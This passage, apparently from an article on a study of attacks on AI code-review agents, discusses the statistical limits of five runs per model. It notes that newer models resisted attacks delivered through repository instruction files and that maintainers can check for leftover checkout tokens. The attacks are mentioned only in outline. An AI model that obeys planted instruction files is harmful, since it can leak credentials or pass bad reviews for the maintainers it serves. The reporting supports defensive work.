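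The researchers ran each attack only five times per model, and they calculate that no successes in five runs is consistent with a success rate as high as 43.4 percent. Similarly, one failed review out of five is a 20 percent failure rate, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. The models have also changed since then. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 already resisted attacks through instruction files that worked on older models from the same companies. Maintainers can still check whether checkout leaves a token behind in their own workflows, because that doesn't depend on the model.
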